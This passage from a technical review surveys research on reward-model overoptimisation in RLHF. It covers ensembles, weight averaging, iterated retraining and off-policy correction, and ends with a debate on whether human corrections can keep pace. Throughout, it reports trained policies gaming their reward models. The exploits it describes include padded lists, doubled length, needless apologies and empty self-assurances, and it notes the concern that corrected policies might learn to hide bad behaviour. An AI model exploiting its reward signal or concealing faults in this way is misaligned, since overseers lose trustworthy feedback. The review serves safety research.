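Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Larger proxies and more data also raised the gold reward, and ensembles raised it further, even when the proxies were almost as large as the policy. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can effectively counter overoptimisation.

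### Eisenstein and colleagues' tests on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion two months later. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as in the Cambridge experiment. The members of a pretraining ensemble each come from a different pretraining run, so they were also trained on different samples of web text.

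They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful replies in a conversation, and summarising news articles without adding anything the article does not support. The first two used human preferences, which for the Reddit task came from Stiennon and colleagues. The third used a reward model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. A larger T5 reward model scored the resulting policies. Because it was trained on the same data as the proxies and might share their errors, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare the outputs.

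Pretraining ensembles did best. With the largest reward models and best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, outputs chosen by a pretraining ensemble's mean score beat the starting model's outputs 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. For helpful replies with best-of-32 sampling, the rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, respectively.

The gaps were wider under PPO, especially with small reward models. The table gives the larger reward model's average score for helpful replies after training with the smallest proxies. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

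| KL penalty weight | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality was already falling when the penalty weight dropped from 0.1 to 0.05. The pretraining ensemble kept improving down to 0.05 and lost much less quality at 0.025, but it eventually overoptimised. With larger proxies, scores under pretraining ensembles did not fall at any penalty weight the researchers tried. PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimisation than the T5 evaluator's, which supports the concern that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxies misses some of the same faults.

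The rule for combining scores made little difference. Taking the mean usually worked best or close to it, and more cautious rules were slightly better only with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries. On the factual summaries, neither kind of ensemble helped much.

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the outputs and found five exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded:

- Helpful replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them, but the share rose to about half under the ensemble.
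- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied more, and the longest stretch they shared with the post doubled.
- Factual summaries became very short.
- Factual summaries left out numbers, which reduces the risk of getting one wrong.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs in the training data, but underestimate it far from that data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the Reddit data, for instance, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every member could learn to reward length.

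Penalising the spread between reward models may not help if they all reward length. For example, if three models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 characters, they add 18, 20 and 22 points at 2,000 extra characters. The mean minus the standard deviation is still 18.4, and it keeps rising with length. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 eventually makes the combined score fall, because variance grows with the square of the extra length, but only after 15,000 extra characters.

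### Why their conclusions differ

Although the two groups drew different conclusions, both found that ensembles almost always beat single reward models, and that PPO could still overoptimise an ensemble if the KL penalty was too weak.

The main difference is the source of the labels. In the simulations by Coste and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's score was correct by definition, so if that model gave lists higher scores, a policy that wrote more of them appeared to improve. Human preference data contains the labellers' errors, and every reward model in the ensemble learns the same ones.

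The artificial label noise also suited ensembles. Random flips favour no particular feature, and they made the members disagree more, which helped the minimum and the variance penalty because both rely on disagreement. A human tendency to choose longer summaries, by contrast, biases every member in the same direction. This difference may also explain why cautious rules clearly beat the mean in one set of experiments and hardly mattered in the other.

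The researchers also trained for different lengths of time. Coste and colleagues stopped PPO after 3,000 steps and tracked the changes within each run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps on each task, roughly to convergence, and repeated the training for every penalty weight. A policy that trains for longer has more chances to find an exploit that all the ensemble members share.

The Google experiments are the better guide for a developer who trains on human preferences. Their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger models. But the members of an ensemble share exploits because they all learn from the same comparisons, and that is true whatever their size.

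### What adding more members can achieve

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The theorem assumes that a training procedure produces reward models r₁, …, rₙ as independent random draws, and r̄ is the average that infinitely many draws would give. As n grows, the policy that is optimal for the mean of the n models under a given KL penalty approaches the true reward of the policy that is optimal for r̄. The expected gap in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

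If the procedure is unbiased, r̄ equals the true reward and the ensemble approaches the best result possible under that KL penalty. If it is biased, the policy still converges, but to whatever r̄ rewards. Adding models to the ensemble makes the error more predictable but does not remove it. For example, if reward models overrate an exploit by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between training runs, the mean of nine models will typically overrate it by 1 to 3 points, and the mean of 900 by 1.9 to 2.1.

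The proof works in two steps. The mean of n independent models typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. And if two reward functions differ little on the starting model's outputs, the policies that are optimal for them earn similar true reward. The second step involves a constant that could be as large as

exp(2M/β) / β,

where M is the largest absolute reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 5 billion. The theorem therefore says how the gap shrinks but not how many models a developer needs, and under strong optimisation pressure the number could be huge. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles. Their result fits Eisenstein and colleagues' findings, though. All members of a fine-tuning ensemble inherit the quirks of one pretraining run, while a pretraining ensemble averages over those quirks and keeps only the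 faults that come from shared data and design.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same limit in terms of correlation. If k judges have errors of equal variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

Averaging k judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is as good as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In an audit of reward models from three families, panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

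The paper also bounds how much best-of-n can overstate the quality of the output it selects. If v is the variance of the judges' mean error, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log n), apart from a constant for each prompt. A panel worth 1.5 independent judges has the same bound with best-of-64 as one judge has with best-of-16. Four truly independent judges would have that bound with best-of-65,536. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another model's scores, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all the judges share.

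Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting errors shared by all the judges requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about it. If four judges all give an answer a high score, the answer may be good or they may all be overrating it, and the scores are the same either way.

They also tried six ways of combining scores from five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each primary-school maths problem, including the mean, the minimum, a penalty for uncertainty, and weights based on the correlations. None of the others chose correct answers significantly more or less often than the mean. The mean chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for the average single reward model, although more than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The model writing the answers was weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct, so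 the experiment could easily have missed small differences between the methods.

### An ensemble of different model families

Developers can look for more diversity by combining models that different organisations built. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, did this on GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school maths problems. They asked a language model whether an answer was correct and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, judged its own answers, and its accuracy soon rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers.

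When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeat its final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that this exploits language models' tendency to agree with whatever they read.

They then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators: the policy and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as before. The policy had learned to produce empty phrases that raised the scores from most of the evaluators.

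Combining the scores too leniently probably wasn't the problem, because averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to a single low score. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and one puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.31. The four models shared a weakness even though they came from different organisations. They were also small general models answering a question, and trained reward models might have resisted for longer.

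A much smaller change worked better. When the evaluation prompt included the true answer for 1% of the problems, accuracy fell only slightly in extended training, and at 10% it stayed stable. Afrin and Shihab's result implies that this kind of outside evidence is needed. It is easy to get in mathematics, but most tasks that need a reward model have no list of true answers.

### Cheaper ensembles

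An ordinary ensemble of k reward models takes about k times as much compute to train and run as a single model. The compute needed to run it matters because the ensemble scores every output the policy produces in training. Pretraining each member separately takes far more compute, though Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models for others to use. Several methods try to keep the benefits of an ensemble with less compute, and a developer who retrains the reward model in rounds can also combine models from successive rounds.

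In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the reward models' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune M reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and sometimes the starting checkpoint. They then average each parameter across the M models to produce one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the M.

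WARM can average the parameters of its reward models because they are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, and they stay close enough that models partway between them are also accurate. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. WARM therefore can't use separate pretraining runs, which were the most effective source of diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

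WARM has an advantage over averaging scores when labels are noisy. Each training run memorises wrong labels in its own way, and averaging the weights tends to keep what the runs have in common and lose what each one memorised. In tests on summarisation, averaging more models, up to ten, raised peak quality and delayed its collapse. In an automatic evaluation, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

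Low-rank adapters reduce the computing resources needed to train and store an ensemble of reward models. The developer freezes the pretrained model and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 32,768 parameters, less than 1% of the original 4.2 million. The members of the ensemble share the pretrained model, and each has its own set of corrections. Every member must still score every output separately, so adapters reduce running time much less than they reduce storage.

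Ensemble members that share almost all their weights tend to agree too much. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor estimates of uncertainty, and added a term to the training loss to make the adapters differ more. The term is based on the rank of the matrix formed by joining all the adapters, which is no higher than that of a single adapter if they are identical. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so the method maximises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. However, adapters with very different weights can still overrate the same exploit.

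In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the diversity inside one model. They copy each of the model's feed-forward layers into eight "experts". One expert handles all text, and a router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven, so that the experts specialise. They train the model on preferences, then merge each layer's experts into a single layer by a weighted average, using 1,000 comparisons to choose the weights.

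In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged model scored outputs as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single model and four for the ensemble. When the merged model had four or six active experts, policies trained with it generally reached higher gold reward than those trained with the ensemble or with WARM, though this version of WARM averaged only three models.

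The direct comparison of outputs was closer. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the policy from the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Gold reward still declined after its peak. With six experts, the merged model declined while an unmerged version generally kept improving, so merging may have lost some of the protection. The gold model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so the experiment could not reveal faults that came from those preferences.

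| Method | Training cost | Cost of scoring, relative to one model | What makes the members differ | Separate scores to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ensemble | k pretraining runs and k fine-tuning runs | about k | Pretraining data and seed, fine-tuning seed | Yes |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | k fine-tuning runs | about k | Fine-tuning seed | Yes |
| WARM | M fine-tuning runs | 1 | Settings, data order, starting checkpoint | No |
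| Adapter ensemble | k small adapters | up to about k | Adapter weights, pushed apart in training | Yes |
| UMM-RM | about twice one fine-tuning run | 1 | Which text each expert handles | No |

Merging several reward models into one saves compute, but developers can then no longer use disagreement between the models as a signal. Only one score is left, so they can't take the minimum of the scores, penalise their spread, or flag outputs on which the models differ. If a policy is already close to an exploit, losing that signal may matter more than the compute saved.

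The methods that use less compute add no new information about what people want, so they all inherit the faults of the preference data. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust reward models, including the one that Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained on answers from mixed-up prompts. All three scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones. During PPO, the policy's responses became more biased with all three, and did so much faster with WARM than with the other two.

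## Retraining the reward model in rounds

Reward models trained on one set of comparisons cannot learn that people dislike a kind of output no labeller has seen, and combining the models does not change this. Iterated RLHF adds the missing information by having people compare the latest policy's outputs in each round.

### Letting the policy find the errors

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. To patch the fault, a developer would have to identify it, then penalise needless apologies without penalising appropriate ones.

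Iterated RLHF requires less work from the developer, because nobody has to name a fault in the reward model or even know it is there. Labellers compare pairs of the policy's answers, and when one contains a needless apology, they tend to choose the other. The reward model learns from these choices to score such apologies lower.

Optimisation helps because it makes rare exploits common. Suppose the starting model produces a certain bad output once in a million draws. A set of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 outputs, so the chance that the bad one appears is about 0.2%. If training then makes it half of the policy's outputs, about 500 of the next 1,000 pairs will compare it with something else. Ordinary policy training therefore finds the exploit without the separate attacker that adversarial training needs.

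But new comparisons are less useful if developers collect them too late. Once the exploit makes up 99.9% of outputs, only about two pairs in 1,000 will compare it with anything else. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so comparing two versions of an exploit shows which version is better, but not how either compares with an ordinary answer.

Like patching, retraining is reactive, because the policy has to find an exploit before labellers can give it a low rating. But one batch of labels can correct several exploits at once.

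### From Atari games to chat models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran this loop continuously in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots while people compared short clips of the agents' latest behaviour. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agents sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, for example, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

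In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues took reward models from successful training runs, froze them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. In some games, the reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. The same reward models had worked well in the original runs, while people kept correcting them.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic brought retraining in rounds to chat assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few comparisons to learn from, so the researchers used their best policies to collect more comparisons in that range and retrained about once a week. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process, with more than a million comparisons collected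 in weekly batches and five successive versions of the chat model. Meta's researchers retrained for the same reason, since a reward model quickly loses accuracy if it is not trained on outputs from the latest policy.

### A controlled test over four rounds

Developers of commercial models change many things between rounds, so it is hard to tell from their reports which parts of the loop matter. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the parts separately in a simulation with a gold reward model.

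Their policy had 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters on these choices, always starting from the same checkpoint. They then trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (weight 0.0001), and scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

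The researchers varied what they carried over from one round to the next:

| Carried over | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest 1,000 comparisons, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | The latest one, the mean or minimum score across rounds, or an average of the weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
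| Policy | Restart from the original fine-tuned model, continue from the latest policy, or start partway between | Restarting was most robust |

In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances with all three ways of handling the data, if the policy restarted each round. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all rounds was slightly better than using only the latest batch.

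Fresh comparisons help even when their number stays the same. Reward models trained on only the latest batch had 1,000 comparisons in both the first and fourth rounds, yet the policies trained against them did much better in the fourth. Pooling the batches gives the reward model 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, and Wolf and colleagues link its advantage to Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. However, Wolf and colleagues did not try labelling 4,000 of the starting model's outputs all at once, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of pooling depends on working in rounds.

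The first round was also a weak baseline, because Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Part of the gain from pooling may come from passing that threshold, so a developer who begins with 50,000 comparisons would probably see less improvement from the second round.

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers carried over. The average proxy and gold rewards moved closer together with each round, but averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of scores. They rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

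E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2 E[k(r, g)].

Here r and r′ are proxy scores, g and g′ are gold scores, E is an average over pairs of scores, and k measures how close two scores are. The result is zero if the two distributions match. In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved far enough, and it rose fastest in the first round.

A rise in this measure reveals a problem, but the measure can be low even when the reward models disagree. For example, if the proxy scores answer A at 1 and answer B at −1 while the gold model does the opposite, the two score distributions are identical and the discrepancy is zero.

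### Why the policy should restart

Correcting the reward model did not always correct a policy that had already exploited it. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then their outputs had become much less varied. Reinforcement learning can only make an output more likely if the policy sometimes produces it, so even an accurate reward model helps little if the policy almost never produces a good answer.

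Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that averages the policy's weights. If θₖ is the set of weights at the start of round k and θ*ₖ the set at the end, the next round starts from

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − η) θₖ + η θ*ₖ.

When η is 1, each round continues from the latest policy, and when it is 0, each round restarts from the original. Values in between gave steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Restarting avoids this risk but discards whatever the policy had learned correctly.

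Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights did not clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or minimum of their scores did much better and came close to pooling by the fourth round. These ensembles differ from those Coste and colleagues tested because each member learned from the outputs of a different policy.

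### What more frequent rounds cost

Pooling does not require extra labels, but it does require more training. If each round adds m comparisons, the reward model trains on m of them in the first round, 2m in the second, and so on. Over k rounds, the total is

m + 2m + … + km = m k(k + 1)/2.

With four rounds of 1,000 comparisons, the reward models train on 10,000 examples in all, compared with 4,000 if each uses only the latest batch. With 40 rounds, the totals are 820,000 and 40,000. (Each further pass over the data multiplies all these figures equally.)

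If a developer divides a fixed budget of N labels into k equal rounds, the pooled training sets total N(k + 1)/2 labels. Dividing 4,000 labels into 40 rounds instead of four raises this total from 10,000 to 82,000. If the developer also restarts the policy each round, they have to train it 40 times instead of four. Since policy training usually takes more computation than reward-model training, restarting may limit the number of rounds more than pooling does.

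More rounds also do not guarantee that the reward model stops changing. Wolf and colleagues consider a reward model stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs produces the same reward model. A theorem about predictions that alter what they predict guarantees steady progress towards a stable reward model under three conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only slightly.

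RLHF generally does not meet this condition. Under the formula for the best policy, if the penalty weight is 0.0001, raising one output's score by 0.001 multiplies that output's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A policy trained for only 6,000 steps will not change that much, but a small correction to the reward model can still lead it to a different exploit.

### Reweighting old comparisons

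Between rounds, the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays the same. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, update the reward model during this time without collecting any new outputs or labels. They retrain it on the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. For a comparison of answers A and B to prompt x, the weight is

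w = [π(A|x) π(B|x)] / [π₀(A|x) π₀(B|x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the model that wrote the answers. The method multiplies the usual training loss for each comparison by w. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old model to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The probability that a labeller prefers A does not appear in the formula, because it is the same whichever model wrote the answers and so cancels out.

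Developers need to know how probable each answer is under both models. They can calculate this for their own language models by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but not for answers written by people or by a commercial model whose provider keeps the probabilities private. The old model must also give every answer some chance of appearing. Language models normally do, but some common sampling methods rule out improbable tokens.

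Reweighting old data adds no information about what people want, but it can help because a reward model of limited size cannot be accurate everywhere. Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can learn only a straight-line relationship between length and quality. Most of the old answers are short, so it learns that longer is better. Once the policy is writing 300-word answers, reweighting gives the most weight to the few long answers in the old data. The reward model then learns that shorter is better, which is right for the answers it now has to score. Ackermann and colleagues show that ordinary training can leave this kind of error no matter how many old comparisons there are, and that reweighting removes it with enough comparisons.

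In practice, reweighting works only while the policy stays fairly close to the old model. At a KL divergence of d nats, a typical answer from the current policy is about eᵈ times as probable under that policy as under the old model, so a typical pair of its answers has a weight of about e²ᵈ. That is about 7 at 1 nat and 22,000 at 5 nats. Roughly one in e²ᵈ of the old comparisons is a pair like this, so a set of 1,000 would contain more than 100 of them at 1 nat and probably none at 5 nats. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, some policies moved by 200 nats or more.

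Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so doubling the largest weight takes four times as much data to offset. One standard remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a weight of 22,000 becomes about 148. This stops a few comparisons from dominating, but it makes the correction inexact.

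Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues do it at intervals. Their method significantly outperformed standard PPO and several alternatives on summarisation and chat tasks. Reweighting old comparisons can keep each round of labels useful for longer. But only new labels can correct an exploit that never appeared in those comparisons, because reweighting has no examples of it to give more weight to.

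### Showing the reward model the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues update the reward model after every training step. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes as it processes a text. To check whether hidden states carry useful information, the researchers sorted answers by hand into exploits and normal answers. On a scale where 1 means two lists point in the same direction, the average similarity of hidden states was 0.67 between exploits, 0.75 between normal answers, and only 0.45 between an exploit and a normal answer.

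An ordinary reward model condenses the prompt and answer into one list of numbers, e, and calculates the score from it. R2M adds a small attention module that condenses the policy's hidden states into a second list, h, of the same length. It then calculates the score from

(1 − ω) h + ω e.

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, so the reward model's representation of the text always gets more weight than the policy's hidden states.

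After each policy update, R2M takes a group of answers to the same prompt, usually eight, and picks the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. It trains on this pair as if a labeller had preferred the higher-scoring answer. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores within the group, because the policy's answers become more alike over time and their scores bunch together. R2M updates only the attention module and the final scoring layer, which adds little computation to training.

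With R2M, policies trained from Llama 3 8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers, up from 28.4% with a fixed reward model. Updating the scoring layer without the policy's hidden states gave 31.0%, and replacing those states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the states accounted for some of the improvement. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

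These gains do not clearly show that R2M protects against exploits. In the apology case, the reward model would probably score a needlessly apologetic answer highest in its group. R2M would then treat that answer as preferred, and both parts of the loss would strengthen the mistake. The hidden states might help separate apologetic answers from the rest, but a human labeller is still needed to show which kind people prefer. R2M is therefore better seen as a way to adapt a mostly sound reward model between rounds than as a replacement for new labels.

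### Whether corrections can keep up

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of FAR.AI considers training methods in which a helper model, such as a reward model, guides a main model. Gleave accepts that people can correct the helper during training, but warns that the main model may find exploits faster than people can respond.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with Gleave in a public exchange. He argued that a reward model only has to score the current policy's outputs well enough until the next batch of labels arrives, not withstand every possible attack. If the reward model is easy to exploit, developers will need new labels more often, and so more labels in total for the same improvement. Greenblatt expected larger models to need fewer labels, as they had so far, and thought that companies had strong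 commercial reasons to reduce the number further. He also saw most reward-model exploits as harmless failures that make a product somewhat worse.

Gleave agreed that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but thought this might take an enormous number of labels. Suppose an answer can contain any combination of 20 misleading features. Twenty corrections may be enough if the reward model learns to discount each feature wherever it appears, but it needs more than a million if it has to see every combination separately. Gleave also pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had made models harder to attack but not robust, and saw no reason why RLHF, which trains against exploits only incidentally, would do better.

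Tseng and colleagues' Go experiments offer some support for this, because KataGo kept losing to slight variants of attacks it had already trained against. A reward model that generalised as poorly would need a great many labels. But a Go program has to withstand any opponent, while in Greenblatt's argument a reward model only has to withstand one policy for a limited time.

Wolf and colleagues' simulation is closer to the situation the two were discussing, and it partly supports each of them. As Greenblatt would predict, 1,000 new labels per round were enough to make the reward model more accurate on the outputs the policy was producing, without making it robust in general. But the gains levelled off while some overoptimisation remained. The experiment used one small policy, so we can't tell from it whether stronger policies need more labels.

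Gleave argued that RLHF takes relatively little optimisation because it mostly brings out abilities that the model acquired in earlier training. Teaching a model to do something better than any human example it has seen would take far more optimisation, and developers might not be able to collect labels quickly enough to keep up. Greenblatt saw no particular reason why the trend towards needing fewer labels would reverse.

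They also disagreed about whether exploiting a reward model does lasting damage to the policy. Gleave worried that once training has rewarded bad behaviour, a later correction might teach the policy to hide that behaviour rather than stop it. Greenblatt doubted that short periods of exploitation would greatly affect how the policy generalises. The policies that never recovered in Wolf and colleagues' experiment show that damage can last, but the damage there was less varied outputs, not concealment.

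Gleave's essay suggests periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with the latest reward model. An exploit could then succeed once without lasting harm, as long as it did not work again. Developers could also compare policies trained against the older and newer reward models, since a large difference in behaviour might reveal an exploit. Wolf and colleagues' results with restarts support the basic idea. In the exchange with Greenblatt, Gleave proposed a stricter version, in which developers train a trial policy, collect labels on its outputs, return to the checkpoint, and move on only when people approve of what the retrained reward model produces. Comparing the number of labels this takes with the number ordinary RLHF uses would measure how much extra labelling poor robustness requires.

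Greenblatt also mentioned that developers can train a policy directly on preference pairs, so that there is no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain but be harder to see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, which supports his suspicion.

The two discussed the subject again under Gleave, McLean and colleagues' *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), and by then they disagreed less. Gleave mostly accepted that, for ordinary RLHF with regular human feedback, the problem with poor robustness is that it requires too many labels. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which he considered unlikely to be very dangerous. He was still concerned about tasks too complex for people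 to judge. A labeller who can't tell that an answer is bad can't correct the reward model that overrates it, however many rounds of comparisons the developers collect.

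## What goes wrong when the policy supplies the reward model's training data

In iterated RLHF, the reward model is retrained on labels of the latest policy's outputs, so the policy affects what the reward model learns next. Ordinary training ignores this effect and treats the reward model as fixed within each round. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the process can then settle on a bad policy even if every label is accurate, a failure they call alignment collapse. When labellers make mistakes, retraining also passes those mistakes on to the reward model.

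### How accurate labels can lead to a bad policy

Gauthier and colleagues' simplest simulation is easiest to follow in one dimension. The policy chooses a number y, and the true quality of its choice is

U(y) = 10 exp(−0.3 (y − 2)²),

which peaks at 10 when y = 2. The reward model can learn only a straight line through zero, r(y) = wy. The policy also pays a cost of 0.1y² for moving away from zero, which plays the part of the KL penalty.

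For a given slope w, the policy's best choice is y = 5w. Retraining then sets w = U(y)/y, so that the line gives the correct score for the policy's latest choice. If the policy and the reward model take turns making small adjustments, starting from a positive slope, they settle at about y = 3.97, where both conditions hold and the true quality is only 3.1.

The reward model scores this output exactly right but scores the alternatives incorrectly. Its line gives a lower score to a smaller y, although true quality rises steeply as y decreases. Collecting more labels would not help, because they would all come from the one point where the line already fits.

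A policy that took retraining into account would do much better. The retrained reward model would correctly score whichever y the policy settled on, so the policy would earn U(y) − 0.1y². That is highest at about y = 1.94, where the true quality is almost 10.

### The effective reward

To turn this idea into a training method, Gauthier and colleagues calculate how the policy's reward responds to a change in the policy once retraining is included. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and J(θ, φ) the policy's average reward after the KL penalty. The reward model's parameters after retraining depend on the policy's outputs, so they are a function φ*(θ). The chain rule then gives

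dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

Ordinary training follows only the first term, which raises the probability of outputs that score highly on the current reward model. The second term multiplies the effect of a change in the policy's outputs on the reward model's parameters by the effect of that parameter change on the policy's reward.

An influence function measures how far a single output shifts the parameters. It is the rate at which a trained model's parameters change as one training example gets more weight:

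I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that example, and the minus sign means the parameters move towards a better fit. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Its inverse makes the shift smaller in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the parameters.

With this substitution, the two terms combine into an ordinary reinforcement learning update with a different reward, which Gauthier and colleagues call the effective reward:

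r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

The vector g is the gradient of the score, averaged over the policy's outputs. The extra term therefore estimates how much the policy's average score would rise or fall if retraining gave this output a little more weight. Suppose the policy in the example is at 3.97 and tries 3.9. The line predicts a score of 3.09, but the true quality is 3.39, so retraining on this output would raise the slope. The extra term is about 0.29, far more than the 0.05 of proxy reward the policy loses, and it moves the policy back towards the peak.

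The extra term rewards anything that raises later scores, whether or not those scores are accurate. If labels on good answers also led the reward model to overrate some bad ones, the term would reward that too. If labellers make mistakes, a policy that anticipates retraining can gain by producing outputs that the labellers overrate.

The researchers' method, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of this term to the reward. It ignores H and replaces g with the gradient for the output itself. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the correction becomes

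−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²,

where γ sets its strength. Writing c for γ‖∇r‖², the corrected reward is (1 − c)r + cU, a blend of the proxy reward and the true quality. The correction always counts against overrated outputs, but developers can calculate it only if they already know the true quality.

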